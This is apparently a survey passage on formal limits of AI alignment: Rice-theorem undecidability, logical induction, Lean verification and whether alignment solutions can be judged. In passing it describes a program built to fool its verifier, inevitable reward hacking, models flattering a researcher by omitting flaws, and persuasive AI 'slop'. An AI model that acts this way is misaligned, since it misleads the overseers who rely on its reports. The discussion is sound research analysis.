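Other papers claim to prove that nobody can verify alignment at all. Most rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with a program designed to fool its checker. Suppose a verifier V could examine any program and always report correctly whether it is aligned. Somebody could then write a program that runs V on its own code and does the opposite of what V reports:

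- If V reports that the program is aligned, it gives a misaligned answer.
- If V reports that the program is misaligned, it behaves perfectly.

V is wrong about this program in both cases, so no such verifier can exist. Rice proved that this holds for every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. His theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is written, such as its length.

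Real computers have limited memory, so in principle somebody could check everything they might do, but Melo and colleagues reply that such a check would take a far larger computer, which would itself need checking. Even a simple network with a 300-bit input has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible inputs.

But Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. It also implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers have proved many particular sorting programs correct, because they wrote them in a way that made the proof possible. The controller for the water tank is another example.

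Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Their simplest design runs each answer through a judge, a program that decides whether the answer is acceptable. If the judge rejects the answer, the system gives a safe default answer instead. This guarantees that every answer passes the judge, provided the system always finishes its calculation. An agent that runs a language model in a loop might never finish, so they suggest forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps.

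They take the judge as given and admit that defining it is the main difficulty. A proof that every answer passes the judge protects people only if the judge rejects everything dangerous, including answers whose dangers no person would notice.

A 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether an AI would harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions this use of the theorem. Using a different formal description of traits such as being moral or contained, Fox finds that the theorem doesn't generally settle whether a machine has such a trait.

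### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that it is possible to verify a single fixed, finite system. But he argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. He also argues that having a second AI supervise it would not help, because a sufficiently capable supervisor would need a supervisor too. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

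This conclusion also depends on allowing arbitrary changes. If the tank's controller may rewrite any part of itself except a rule that switches the pump off above 94 litres, the proof still holds after every change. Similarly, a more advanced system could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Löb's theorem makes this harder if the system must also prove that its own method of proof is sound, but an outside checker would not have to prove that.

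Gumbau Mezquita discusses safeguards of this kind but considers them a sacrifice because they limit a system's freedom to change. He defines a general AI as one that can rewrite itself without such limits. People who want an AI for tasks such as designing a drug or running a factory may not mind if it fails to meet this definition. His theorem does not show that such tasks require unlimited self-modification.

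*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues from Gödel's theorem that full alignment is impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI will encounter true statements that its formal system cannot prove, so it will have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data and may behave unpredictably. It therefore recommends having many partly aligned AI systems that compete and keep one another in check. But Gödel's theorem shows only that some true statements cannot be proved within a given formal system, and a safety claim such as "this system will never overflow the tank" need not be one of them. A system can also be unpredictable without doing harm, just as a strong chess program makes only legal moves even though nobody can predict them all.

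### How much people and machines must communicate

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies the limits of alignment without using undecidability. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), he asked how long people and capable AI systems would need to coordinate. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives limits that apply even to perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power.

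His model has N participants, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The participants start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree once their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases they must exchange at least about

M N² log(1/ε)

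bits, ignoring a constant factor. With 1,000 objectives, ten participants and ε = 0.01, this is about 660,000 bits, or less text than a short novel. The limit is a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives is enormous, as it would be if people needed a separate objective for almost every situation.

A second, more worrying limit is that, for a broad class of ways of communicating, the number of bits also grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, D. If it takes 300 yes-or-no facts to describe a situation, D is again about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Participants with limited computing power also have to learn about situations from samples, so they will miss some rare and harmful ones. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without being what people wanted, is inevitable across such a large range of situations.

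These worst-case results show that some objectives and beliefs make agreement this difficult, but human values may have patterns that make it much easier. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and focusing on the situations most important for safety. His results are a reason not to try to give an AI every human value, but they don't rule out narrower goals, such as making it accept correction. Agreement in his model concerns only how participants score situations, so an AI could agree with people about every score and still act differently.

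### If alignment is impossible

Some conjectures turn out to be false, and the conjecture that people can align very capable AI systems might be one of them. Rice's theorem does not show this. It establishes that

for every verifier, there is a program that it judges wrongly.

A proof that alignment is impossible would have to establish that

every program above a certain level of capability is misaligned.

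A single safe and very capable program that came with its own proof would disprove the second statement but not the first. A weaker result might show only that no affordable training method reliably finds the safe programs. That could be just as bad for people in practice, but it would leave open whether someone could build a safe program another way.

As Lynch found in computer science, an impossibility proof needs an exact statement. Proving the second statement would require definitions of "capability" and "misaligned", and even the weaker result would require a definition of "safe". Someone who thinks human values are too vague to define mathematically cannot consistently claim a mathematical proof that no machine could follow them.

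The definition also has to be good. Suppose somebody calls an AI misaligned if its continued existence would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Then an AI that looked after people for a trillion years before this happened would count as misaligned, while one that killed everybody within a year and then switched itself off might not. A proof that every advanced AI is misaligned in this sense would be precise but would give people little reason to abandon alignment.

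A proof of the second statement with an adequate definition would give people a strong reason not to build systems above that level of capability. A proof with more doubtful assumptions could still be useful, because researchers could look for an assumption to drop. Thornley did this with his own theorem about the shutdown button when he proposed agents with gaps in their preferences.

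## Logical induction: an open problem that received a recognised answer

Most mathematical problems that alignment researchers have stated are still open, but one from MIRI's 2014 agenda was answered two years later. The problem is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to claims that follow from what it knows but which it has not had time to prove or compute. MIRI wanted an answer because an AI system that reasons about its own code, or about a successor's, has to guess the results of calculations it cannot finish. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed treating the probabilities as prices in a stock market.

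### Betting on an unproved theorem

Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about facts we have to observe, such as how a coin landed, but not with uncertainty about facts we could calculate, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The definition of π already settles that question, so answering it takes only calculation.

The trouble comes from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, A implies B unless A is true and B is false, so every claim implies every true claim. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and anyone who follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, they must be just as sure that it isn't. The theory therefore never allows a probability of 10 per cent, which is what most people would give.

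Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and people whose probabilities obey the rules can't fall for one. But a person who gives a digit of π a 10 per cent chance of having a particular value can still be caught, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can bet against them without risk. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, anyone can run a Dutch book by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't.

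### Earlier partial answers

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker rules for reasoners with limited time. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities to be consistent across every sentence of a formal language. For example, every theorem gets probability 1 and every contradiction gets 0. These probabilities describe the beliefs a reasoner would have after thinking forever, and no algorithm can compute them.

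Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 suggested that a reasoner could ignore the rule about implication until somebody had proved the implication. This allows a probability of 10 per cent for the digit of π, but it doesn't explain why 10 per cent is better than 90.

In 2012 Abram Demski described an algorithm whose probabilities get closer to consistent ones the longer it runs. But being right eventually is a weak requirement. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0, change this to 1 whenever it found a proof, and end up certain of every theorem. Consistency in the limit also doesn't stop a reasoner from being sure both that a program will print 0 and that it will print 1, right up until the program finishes. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities with better properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no algorithm could approximate them.

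By early 2016 MIRI had formal definitions of two things a good reasoner should do before it has proofs. It should recognise patterns in what is provable, for example that two claims about a program exclude each other. It should also recognise statistical patterns, for example that about a tenth of the digits of π seem to be 7s. Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction while looking for a method that did both.

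### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and his co-authors no longer required a reasoner to avoid every Dutch book, only those that somebody could find efficiently. Their criterion has five parts:

1. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell shares.
2. A deductive process adds a finite number of proved sentences to a list each day. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
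3. Traders look at the prices up to and including today's and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader is a program that has to produce its strategy for day n in polynomial time.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.
5. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

"Possible" has an exact meaning here. A world labels every sentence true or false. On day n, a world is still possible if it agrees with every sentence on the list and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Write Tᵢ for the trader's deal on day i, counting both the shares and the cash, and W(T) for what T is worth in world W. The trader exploits the market if the values

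W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

have a lower limit but no upper limit, taken over every day n and every world W still possible on that day.

For example, suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every number it receives, and sentence n is the claim that it does so for the number n. Every sentence is true, but the market prices each one at $0.50. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process proves the sentence, then buys a share in that day's sentence. It gains $0.50 on each share and never has more than $0.50 at risk, so its gains have no limit and the market fails the criterion.

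The trader has to wait because each unsettled share might still be worthless. Suppose the deductive process proves sentence n on day n², and an impatient trader buys one share every day. By day 100 it has gained $5 on the ten proved sentences but spent $45 on 90 unproved ones, so it could be down $40. This possible loss keeps growing, so the impatient trader does not exploit the market. A patient trader buys only on days 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. It takes about 180 years to gain $2, but it still exploits the market because the criterion sets no deadline for the gains.

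A market can also misprice sentences forever if the errors shrink fast enough. If the prices of true sentences are $0.50, $0.75, $0.875 and so on, a trader who buys one share of each will never gain more than $1 in total.

Some traders can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the deductive process can prove "A or B" but can't prove A alone or B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once the proof appears they are worth at least $10 in every possible world. A trader who could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market, even though neither kind of share ever pays out.

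### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The main difficulty is that the prices have to be set based on the traders' trades, which themselves depend on the prices.

Some sentences make this circularity worse. One example is "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its share is worth $1. Otherwise the share is worthless. If a trader bought the share below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, it would trade at every price. The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

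Suppose there is only one trader. The algorithm uses a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. If the trader buys 3 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, the rule leaves the price unchanged only at 60 cents, where the trader buys nothing. If the trader always buys one share, the price rises to $1, where it cannot make a profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some set of prices unchanged, however many sentences the trader deals in. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0.

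The algorithm searches through lists of fractions for prices close enough to these. On day n it accepts prices that let the trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all the days, the trader's gains add up to no more than

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.

To deal with every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them all into a single trading firm. It lists them by pairing each computer program with each polynomial time limit, and brings in the kth trader on day k. Some of these traders might take unlimited risks, so the algorithm makes copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy reduces its trades whenever they could cost it more than its budget. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars trades at 2^(−k−b) of its normal size, so the whole firm can lose at most

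Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars,

summed over all k and b.

If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit it too. That copy's gains would grow without limit even after the reduction in size, and the rest of the firm could lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also grow without limit. But the algorithm sets prices at which the firm can never gain more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

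### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the proofs follow the same pattern. If a logical inductor's prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could make money from the fault, so the prices must have the property.

The price of each sentence eventually converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also meet Gaifman's conditions for consistency.

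Logical inductors learn patterns before anybody has proved them. If a program can efficiently write out a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose the only way to check the program that prints 0, 1 or 2 is to run it, and that this takes 2ⁿ days for the number n, which is about three trillion years for n = 50. Once a logical inductor has learned the pattern, it is almost certain of sentence n by day n.

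Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's trust in his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced results without rigorous proofs. In their telling, Hardy checks enough of Ramanujan's claims to start trusting later ones before he can prove them.

If no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of sentences, a logical inductor learns how often the sentences are true. For example, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, as long as no efficient method can predict the digit.

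Logical inductors are also well calibrated. Of the sentences in a series that they price at about 80 cents, about 80 per cent are true, provided this share settles down in the long run. In some series the share may never settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true if a particular distant digit of π, different for each block, is even, and all false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a large true block, most of the sentences priced at 50 cents so far will have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning close to the percentage the price implies.

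A logical inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are, and the price it gives a sentence today approaches the price it expects to give that sentence later. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price approaches 80 cents as n grows. It gets so close that no efficient trader can profitably predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

The theorems on self-trust partly get around the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent relying on proof has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way. If a logical inductor learned that it would later give a claim a probability above 95 per cent, it would already give the claim about 95 per cent or more, without needing to prove its own soundness. For any computable function f, it also becomes confident that its underlying proof system has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer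 symbols. It never becomes certain that the system is consistent, which fits Gödel's result that the system cannot prove its own consistency.

### What the theory leaves out

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)". Each day it must simulate more traders and search lists of possible prices for every sentence they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

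The theorems also guarantee little about how good the prices are on a particular day. From some day onwards, the price of the nth theorem on day n will be within, say, one cent of $1, but that day may be extremely far off. Until then the prices may not even be consistent. On day 17, a logical inductor could give "A and B" a probability of 12 per cent and B only 1 per cent. An adviser to Open Philanthropy had criticised two earlier MIRI papers for guaranteeing good reasoning only eventually, and the same criticism applies to the finished theory.

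*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that researchers had wanted a good reasoner to have. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. The algorithm lacks three others: becoming certain of a general law as it sees more and more instances, running efficiently, and concentrating on the questions that matter for a decision. No algorithm could combine the first of these with consistency in the limit.

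The result is unclear for the last two properties, which are the ability to count old evidence in favour of a new theory and the ability to give sensible answers about what would follow if something false were true. MIRI's agenda needed the second for its version of the prisoner's dilemma. A logical inductor's probability for a disproved claim approaches 0, and no theorem guarantees sensible answers about what would follow from it.

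An abridged draft of *Logical Induction* dated August 2016 proposes "a solution", while the full paper from September offers "a partial solution".

### Who accepted the answer

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account published by the conference Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, presents the criterion and some of the properties that follow from it. Its acceptance showed that specialists outside MIRI considered the work sound and interesting enough to publish, but they didn't have to agree that it would make AI systems safer.

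In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, compared with $500,000 the year before. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. After consulting its own technical advisers, it was still sceptical, on balance, that the research was valuable. Logical induction therefore raised its opinion of MIRI's ability more than its confidence that MIRI was working on the right problems.

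*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a 2019 post, calls logical induction the best framework then available for thinking about logical uncertainty. It also points out that Garrabrant and colleagues had shown only that one particular simulated market meets the logical induction criterion, not that every method meeting it amounts to a market.

The post gives a short proof of this second claim. For any prices that meet the criterion and any efficient trader, it adds a second trader who always does the opposite, selling three shares whenever the first buys three. Their orders cancel out, so a market containing both traders can have those prices. The second trader loses whatever the first gains, but those gains have a limit, so with a large enough budget the second trader never runs out of money. The same argument works for all the efficient traders together. One reader noted a small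 difference from the original construction, where nobody takes the other side of the firm's trades.

### Later changes and uses

Researchers have also found that a market would fail the criterion if it used a logical inductor's final prices from the first day and never changed them, because an efficient trader could exploit it. This is puzzling because those prices are perfectly consistent, so they might seem the best a logical inductor could have. One response is to weaken the criterion so that it accepts them. "Logical Induction" did not start from an earlier definition of good reasoning that could settle which version is right.

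As stated, the criterion applies to one deductive process at a time, so somebody could in principle meet it with an algorithm that has what that process will prove built in and learns nothing. The method that Garrabrant and colleagues describe works for any deductive process, which is a stronger and more interesting property.

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer later extended the approach to decisions, which logical induction had left out. In their 2023 theory, an agent faces a series of choices and has a collection of efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. A rational agent tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the rewards they predict. Like logical induction, the theory describes an agent's long-run behaviour but doesn't make the agent efficient.

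Researchers always hoped that work like this would eventually help with real systems. *Logical Induction*, a University of Cambridge talk announcement, lists the theory's implications "for solving the value alignment problem" among the topics. So far the theory does not seem to have changed how companies align their models. Automated audits, inoculation prompting and debate, which developers and safety researchers now use or study, do not depend on it. A logical inductor has no goals, and an agent that trusts its own later beliefs will not necessarily keep its goals when it changes itself.

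The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently works on a subject much closer to logical induction, because it also wants good estimates of what a computation will do without having to prove it. But ARC requires its estimates to be at least as accurate as sampling for a given amount of computing power, while the theorems about logical inductors give no guarantees for any particular amount.

None of this is evidence against MIRI's original reasons for doing the work, since Yudkowsky had expected versions for real machine learning to come much later. Nobody has yet found such a version of logical induction, but ten years is too short to rule one out.

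### An answer that came with its own criterion

When Valiant posed VP versus VNP in 1979, he stated exactly what would settle it. Nobody had done the same for logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and that researchers listed desirable properties instead. In their paper, they give a definition of good reasoning and prove that some algorithm satisfies it.

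The proof is ordinary mathematics, so a critic would have to find a mistake in it. But someone could accept every theorem in the paper and still regard the problem as unsolved, because they want a method that gives reliable probabilities by next week and don't think the definition captures that. "Logical Induction" claims only that its criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" with limited time.

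The researchers could not simply have chosen a definition to suit their algorithm, though. Leonard Savage had formally stated some of the properties in 1967, and Eells had named others in 1990, long before anyone thought of this kind of market. MIRI had also defined its two requirements in advance, so people could check whether the new method met them. Ten properties follow from a criterion designed for other purposes, which is good evidence that the criterion is natural. It is weaker evidence that the criterion is sufficient, because the researchers compiled the list themselves and their method lacks the two properties a working system would need most.

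Logical induction therefore resembles the definitions of computation that Turing and Church gave in the 1930s more than Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Those definitions made an informal idea of calculation exact. One reason to trust them was that two quite different approaches turned out to describe the same set of computable functions. Logical induction has less support of this kind. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that every method meeting the criterion can take the form of a market, but it starts from the same criterion. The case for the criterion would be stronger if someone began with a different idea of good reasoning and arrived at the same set of methods.

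## Whether a solution to alignment could be recognised

Someone can accept every proof about logical induction and still doubt that it answers the question MIRI asked. If someone claimed to have solved alignment, other people would have to decide whether the proof was correct, whether it proved what they had meant to ask for, and whether it would make real systems safe. Mathematicians are very good at judging the first and fairly good at judging the second, but their work seldom requires them to show that anything is safe.

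### Checking the proof

A proof written in Lean has to pass the kernel, a program that checks each step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Under its rules, a solution is correct if and only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no forbidden assumptions.

This kind of check can find mistakes that readers miss. GPT-5.6 Sol translated almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) into Lean at the author's request, which took eight days. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments, although several independent AI reviews had found nothing wrong. But when the author compared the Lean version with the paper, he or she found that two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that weren't in the paper.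 The kernel had accepted the proof because it was valid for the weaker theorem. Further work removed the extra assumptions.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

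Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the written version controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5. They claim only that the Lean code fails to confirm this step, not that the paper is wrong. They also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is in general even harder than deciding whether a program will halt. Like Rice's theorem, this result covers all possible cases and leaves open whether people can translate a particular paper.

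Knowing that a theorem is true is enough for many purposes. Engineers applying a theorem about AI safety would also rely on an explanation of why it is true, so that they could see which assumptions mattered and what might go wrong if one failed.

### Checking the statement

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. When 1 is subtracted from each, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. Here the sum is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙, which is exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of different powers of 3, different powers of 4 and different powers of 7.

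Aristotle solved a version in which 1 counts as a power of each number, because 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ all equal 1. This makes the problem easy:

1. In order of size, the available powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on.
2. If each power is at most one more than the sum of all those before it, their sums reach every whole number without a gap.
3. The powers of d below any power x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
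4. Adding this up for 3, 4 and 7 gives at least x − 1, so the condition in step 2 always holds.

If the powers have to start at 3, 4 and 7, all these sums are 3 lower and the argument fails.

In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version in their original 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to cover that version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant to ask the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it.

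*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls this a misformalisation, a formal statement that fails to capture the intended problem, and says nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. But Bloom says the people who wrote the Lean version had copied a question that Erdős did ask. According to *Formal Conjectures*, they also included an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The more important difference was between two questions Erdős had asked, and no proof checker could have determined which one he cared about.

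Such errors are common. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians grade 200 answers that an AI system gave to Erdős problems. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős had intended. Often the AI had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term that has several. In one case, the AI solved a problem that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts later pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, though he had stated it correctly in two others.

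People have found some good ways to catch these errors. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrections to its statements. Contributors test new definitions on simple cases with known answers, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the open conjectures. When it succeeds, the statement is usually faulty. Similar tests work on definitions of alignment. For example, Worley's first definition accepts an AI that is indifferent between all options, which shows that the definition needs repair.

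It also helps to agree on a formal statement of the problem before anyone has an answer to defend. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement that was already in the collection, with only superficial changes. But people could write that statement because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published an exact version of the problem. There is no exact version of "the AI tries to do what its user wants" to copy, so people who disagree about how to formalise it cannot settle the dispute by finding a better wording in another paper.

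### Whether judging is easier than producing

People might recognise a good proposal that they couldn't have thought of themselves. Christiano and Leike have both argued that judging alignment proposals is easier than producing them, and Leike's plan to have a human-level AI do alignment research relies on people being able to check the AI's work. The claim is plausible in many fields. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable without knowing how to make one, and scientists usually review a paper in far less time than it took to write.

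The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. P versus NP can suggest that it is, because every problem in NP has, by definition, an easy check for its yes answers. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that runs forever by making it repeat one step, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will run forever. It is also much easier to write a short program with no hidden back door than to show that a stranger's long program has none.

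Wentworth's point leaves open a claim about how research usually goes, but people have to argue separately that the claim holds for alignment, where a proposal might resemble the stranger's program. Once somebody finds a flaw, other people can often confirm it quickly, as with ARC's counterexamples to many entries in its contest on eliciting latent knowledge. When nobody finds a flaw, the proposal may be sound or the judges may have missed one.

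The same difficulty affects people who use an AI as a reviewer. One alignment researcher noted that he can usually check a model's claim that his paper is missing something, but not its claim that the paper looks good. He had already seen models flatter him by not mentioning a basic confusion in his work.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls the kind that is easiest to evaluate "number-go-up" research, because success means a better score on a clear measure. In normal science, people have to interpret the results, but experiments or formal methods such as mathematics still provide a check. In conceptual research, people mostly have to rely on "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks people have a much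 weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to raise models' scores on safety benchmarks, which fits the first description. Much other experimental work on alignment is normal science, such as training a model to misbehave and studying which remedies help. In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith compares a lot of alignment research with biology, physics and computer science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. An argument that highly capable agents will tend to seek power is closer to conceptual research, because nobody can yet observe most of the agents it describes.

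One reader thought these categories were a distraction and that Carlsmith should instead have discussed how easy each piece of work is to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this was what ultimately mattered, but he wanted to explain why some work is easier to verify than other work. His explanation is useful because it suggests that we can make a question easier to judge by finding an experiment that bears on it or by stating part of it precisely enough to prove.

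But a single project can contain all three kinds of work. In the safety case based on debate, people can check the theorem and measure how well a model debates, but they also have to judge whether good debating in training will lead to honesty in use. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, worries that nobody can safely test for catastrophic behaviour directly. Whether results from safer experiments carry over to the dangerous case is partly a conceptual question.

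### Soares on telling real solutions from false ones

In 2023 Soares argued that institutions, like individual researchers, would fail to solve this problem. He imagined a world that had halted AI progress and needed officials to decide which teams could continue. He thought the officials might manage this if AI were a mature science. Several teams would then understand existing systems well enough to predict odd failures before anyone saw them, and to write by hand small programs that do things previously possible only through training. The teams would have competing theories about larger systems, and officials could follow the scientists' consensus about which ones to test.

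Soares expected officials to face a disorderly mix of claims and proposals. One company might point out that its AI rarely says anything offensive, another might report that its model can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third might plan to have many AI systems watch one another. He thought officials would be unable to tell which of these plans would work, and that possibly none would. But the people who want to continue have money and status, and a regulator who can't name the missing idea will find it hard to keep refusing them.

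A reader replied that regulators can refuse everything, citing the review boards that approve American medical experiments. A regulator that did this wouldn't need to recognise a false solution, but it would also turn down a real one. Others objected that the study of neural networks is already a science, even if it is less elegant than physics. A defender of Soares answered that researchers have no way, elegant or not, to predict or explain what particular systems do.

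Leike and Greenblatt, both experts, disagree about how well aligned even current models are, which gives Soares some support. An official who had to choose between them would need to know which tests matter. But the two experts agree on many of the facts, and better experiments could narrow their disagreement without a complete science of how AI systems think.

### When AI systems propose the solutions

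AI systems can produce far more proposals than people can read. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read it" (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026).

A fallible reviewer's approval also becomes less reliable as the number of flawed proposals grows. Suppose reviewers accept every sound proposal and 5 per cent of flawed ones. If they receive five sound proposals and five flawed ones, about 95 per cent of those they accept will be sound. If an AI sends them five sound proposals and 995 flawed ones, they will accept about 50 flawed ones, and only about 9 per cent of the accepted proposals will be sound. Mathematicians can avoid this problem once they have stated a theorem exactly, because Lean's kernel should reject every invalid proof, however many are submitted.

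The example also assumes that the flawed proposals are no more persuasive than before. Training may make them more persuasive by rewarding an AI for work that its reviewers like. Christiano worried in 2026 that AI systems' conceptual research might remain "slop", optimised to do well in the short term. People would then have to spend more of their limited time sorting through it, perhaps during a crisis. He also thought that people might struggle to understand AI systems' solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust and use them. This worry is compatible with his view that judging work is easier than producing it, since an easier task can still take more time than people have.

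AI reviewers could save some of that time, but people would have to know when to believe them. Christiano fears that existing safety methods could fail partly because people might be unable to tell whether an AI has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he proposes first automating the research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, then using the results to help automate conceptual research. For example, experiments might show how to train models to point out weaknesses in their own arguments. Researchers could test such a model on arguments whose flaws they already know. They would still have to judge whether it pointed out weaknesses as reliably in arguments that people could not follow.

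### Which answers people would recognise

People would recognise an answer to any part of alignment that has been stated exactly. Mathematicians could check a disproof of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, or a proof of a theorem about when an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, and agree that the question was closed. People can also recognise progress on failures they can measure, such as a model flattering its users, though they have to keep checking that the test measures what they care about.

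No comparable check exists for a definition of what a person wants, or for the claim that a training method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Researchers might become more confident in such a definition or claim as it withstood criticism and its predictions proved correct. Different people could reasonably become convinced at different times, and some might never be convinced.

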